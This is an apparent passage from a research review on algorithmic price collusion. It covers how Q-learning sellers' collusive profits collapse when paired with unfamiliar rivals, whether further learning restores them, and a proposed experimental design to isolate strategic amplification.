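The last figure follows from the paper's finding that the index was 72% lower on average than in training. An unfamiliar rival eliminated the collusive profits even though the market had not changed. When the rival's costs also changed, the average index was higher than with an unfamiliar rival alone, mainly because the seller with lower costs made high profits.

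The researchers can't fully separate the two causes because of the empty cell. To measure the effect of the environment alone, they would have to move two sellers that trained together into a market with different costs.

The collusion fails because each policy depends on the details of its rival's reactions. With 20 possible prices, a policy must specify a response to 400 pairs of prices. Two sessions can settle on the same high price and still produce different responses to the other pairs. When sellers from two such sessions meet, their combined responses may never lead back to the high price.

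Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 pairs, 15 possible prices and no change in the market. Their index, which is based on prices instead of profits, fell 80%, from 0.669 between agents that had trained together to 0.134 between agents that had not. The average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53. The one-round Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

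They also checked whether the trained pairs were in equilibrium to begin with. For each seller, they froze the partner's policy and calculated the exact best response. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have profited by changing its policy, and the best change raised profits by 17.5% on average. Earlier work had tested a simpler change, a one-round price cut, which is unprofitable in 92% of these pairs. Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 experiment both studies build on, had reported that about half their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium by their own measure.

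Most of the pricing policies were not exact best responses even in the market they were trained in, so their failure with new partners shows that a convention between two learners is fragile. An exact equilibrium could also fail with a new partner, as it did for the robots that kept to different sides of the passage, but the pricing experiments don't test that.

### Whether further learning repairs the loss

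Sellers that keep learning can regain profit they lose when paired with new rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different sessions and let them continue to learn, the sellers' profit gain over the Nash level fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered. According to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), earlier studies found that collusion can return after roughly 40,000 rounds. That would take about four weeks at one price change per minute, or about four and a half years at one per hour.

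Eschenbaum and colleagues found a similar recovery when the rival's costs had changed. After further learning, each seller's average profit gain was between 0.65 and 0.88 on the same scale as the index, about as high as in the original training. The sellers' fixed policies failed with new rivals, but retraining restored profits to nearly their original level. In the fishing game, by contrast, retraining caused the large loss, while fixed policies did well.

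The experiment's design helps explain this stability. Eschenbaum and colleagues chose the demand so that a change in costs alters the prices sellers should charge, but not the Nash profits or the highest joint profits. A market where a small change in costs made collusion unsustainable would be a better test of whether equilibria jump.

Restricting what the algorithms observed also helped the sellers. When each seller could see only its own last price, its policy had to cover 20 situations instead of 400. Sellers that had not trained together then did almost exactly as well as training partners, although the index was high only in the markets with higher costs. With these simpler policies, sellers earned less if they kept learning after changing partners than if their policies stayed fixed.

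Both studies use the same simple kind of algorithm, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cautions that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites a finding that Q-learning sellers do not collude at all if they keep choosing enough prices at random. Random exploration had a similar effect in the cooperation game, where it pushed learners towards mutual defection.

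### The missing comparison with a single agent

None of these experiments isolates strategic amplification, the extra damage that a model error causes because agents respond to one another. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of noise on training. Liu and colleagues measured losses under what is effectively one planner. The pricing studies show that groups can fail when an agent loses its partner, which can't happen to a single agent, but this failure doesn't require a model error.

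To isolate amplification, researchers could make one change to the environment and measure an agent's payoff in four conditions:

1. Everyone retrains in the old environment.
2. Everyone keeps the old policy in the new environment.
3. Only that agent retrains in the new environment.
4. Everyone retrains in the new environment.

The third condition is the single-agent control, because the other agents' behaviour stays the same. The officer moving from city A to city B would lose almost nothing in this condition, but would lose a lot in the fourth because the fisher responds. The first condition matters in games with several equilibria, where retraining with a different random seed can change the payoffs even if the environment stays the same. Researchers would need to repeat it many times to measure how much of a loss is due to chance.

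Liu and colleagues measured fixed policies and full retraining, but did not retrain one agent while the others kept their policies. Eschenbaum and colleagues measured payoffs after both sellers had continued learning, but tested fixed policies in the changed markets only against new partners. Retraining a single agent as a control would require only one more round of training for each agent, against partners with fixed policies, because the trained policies are already available.
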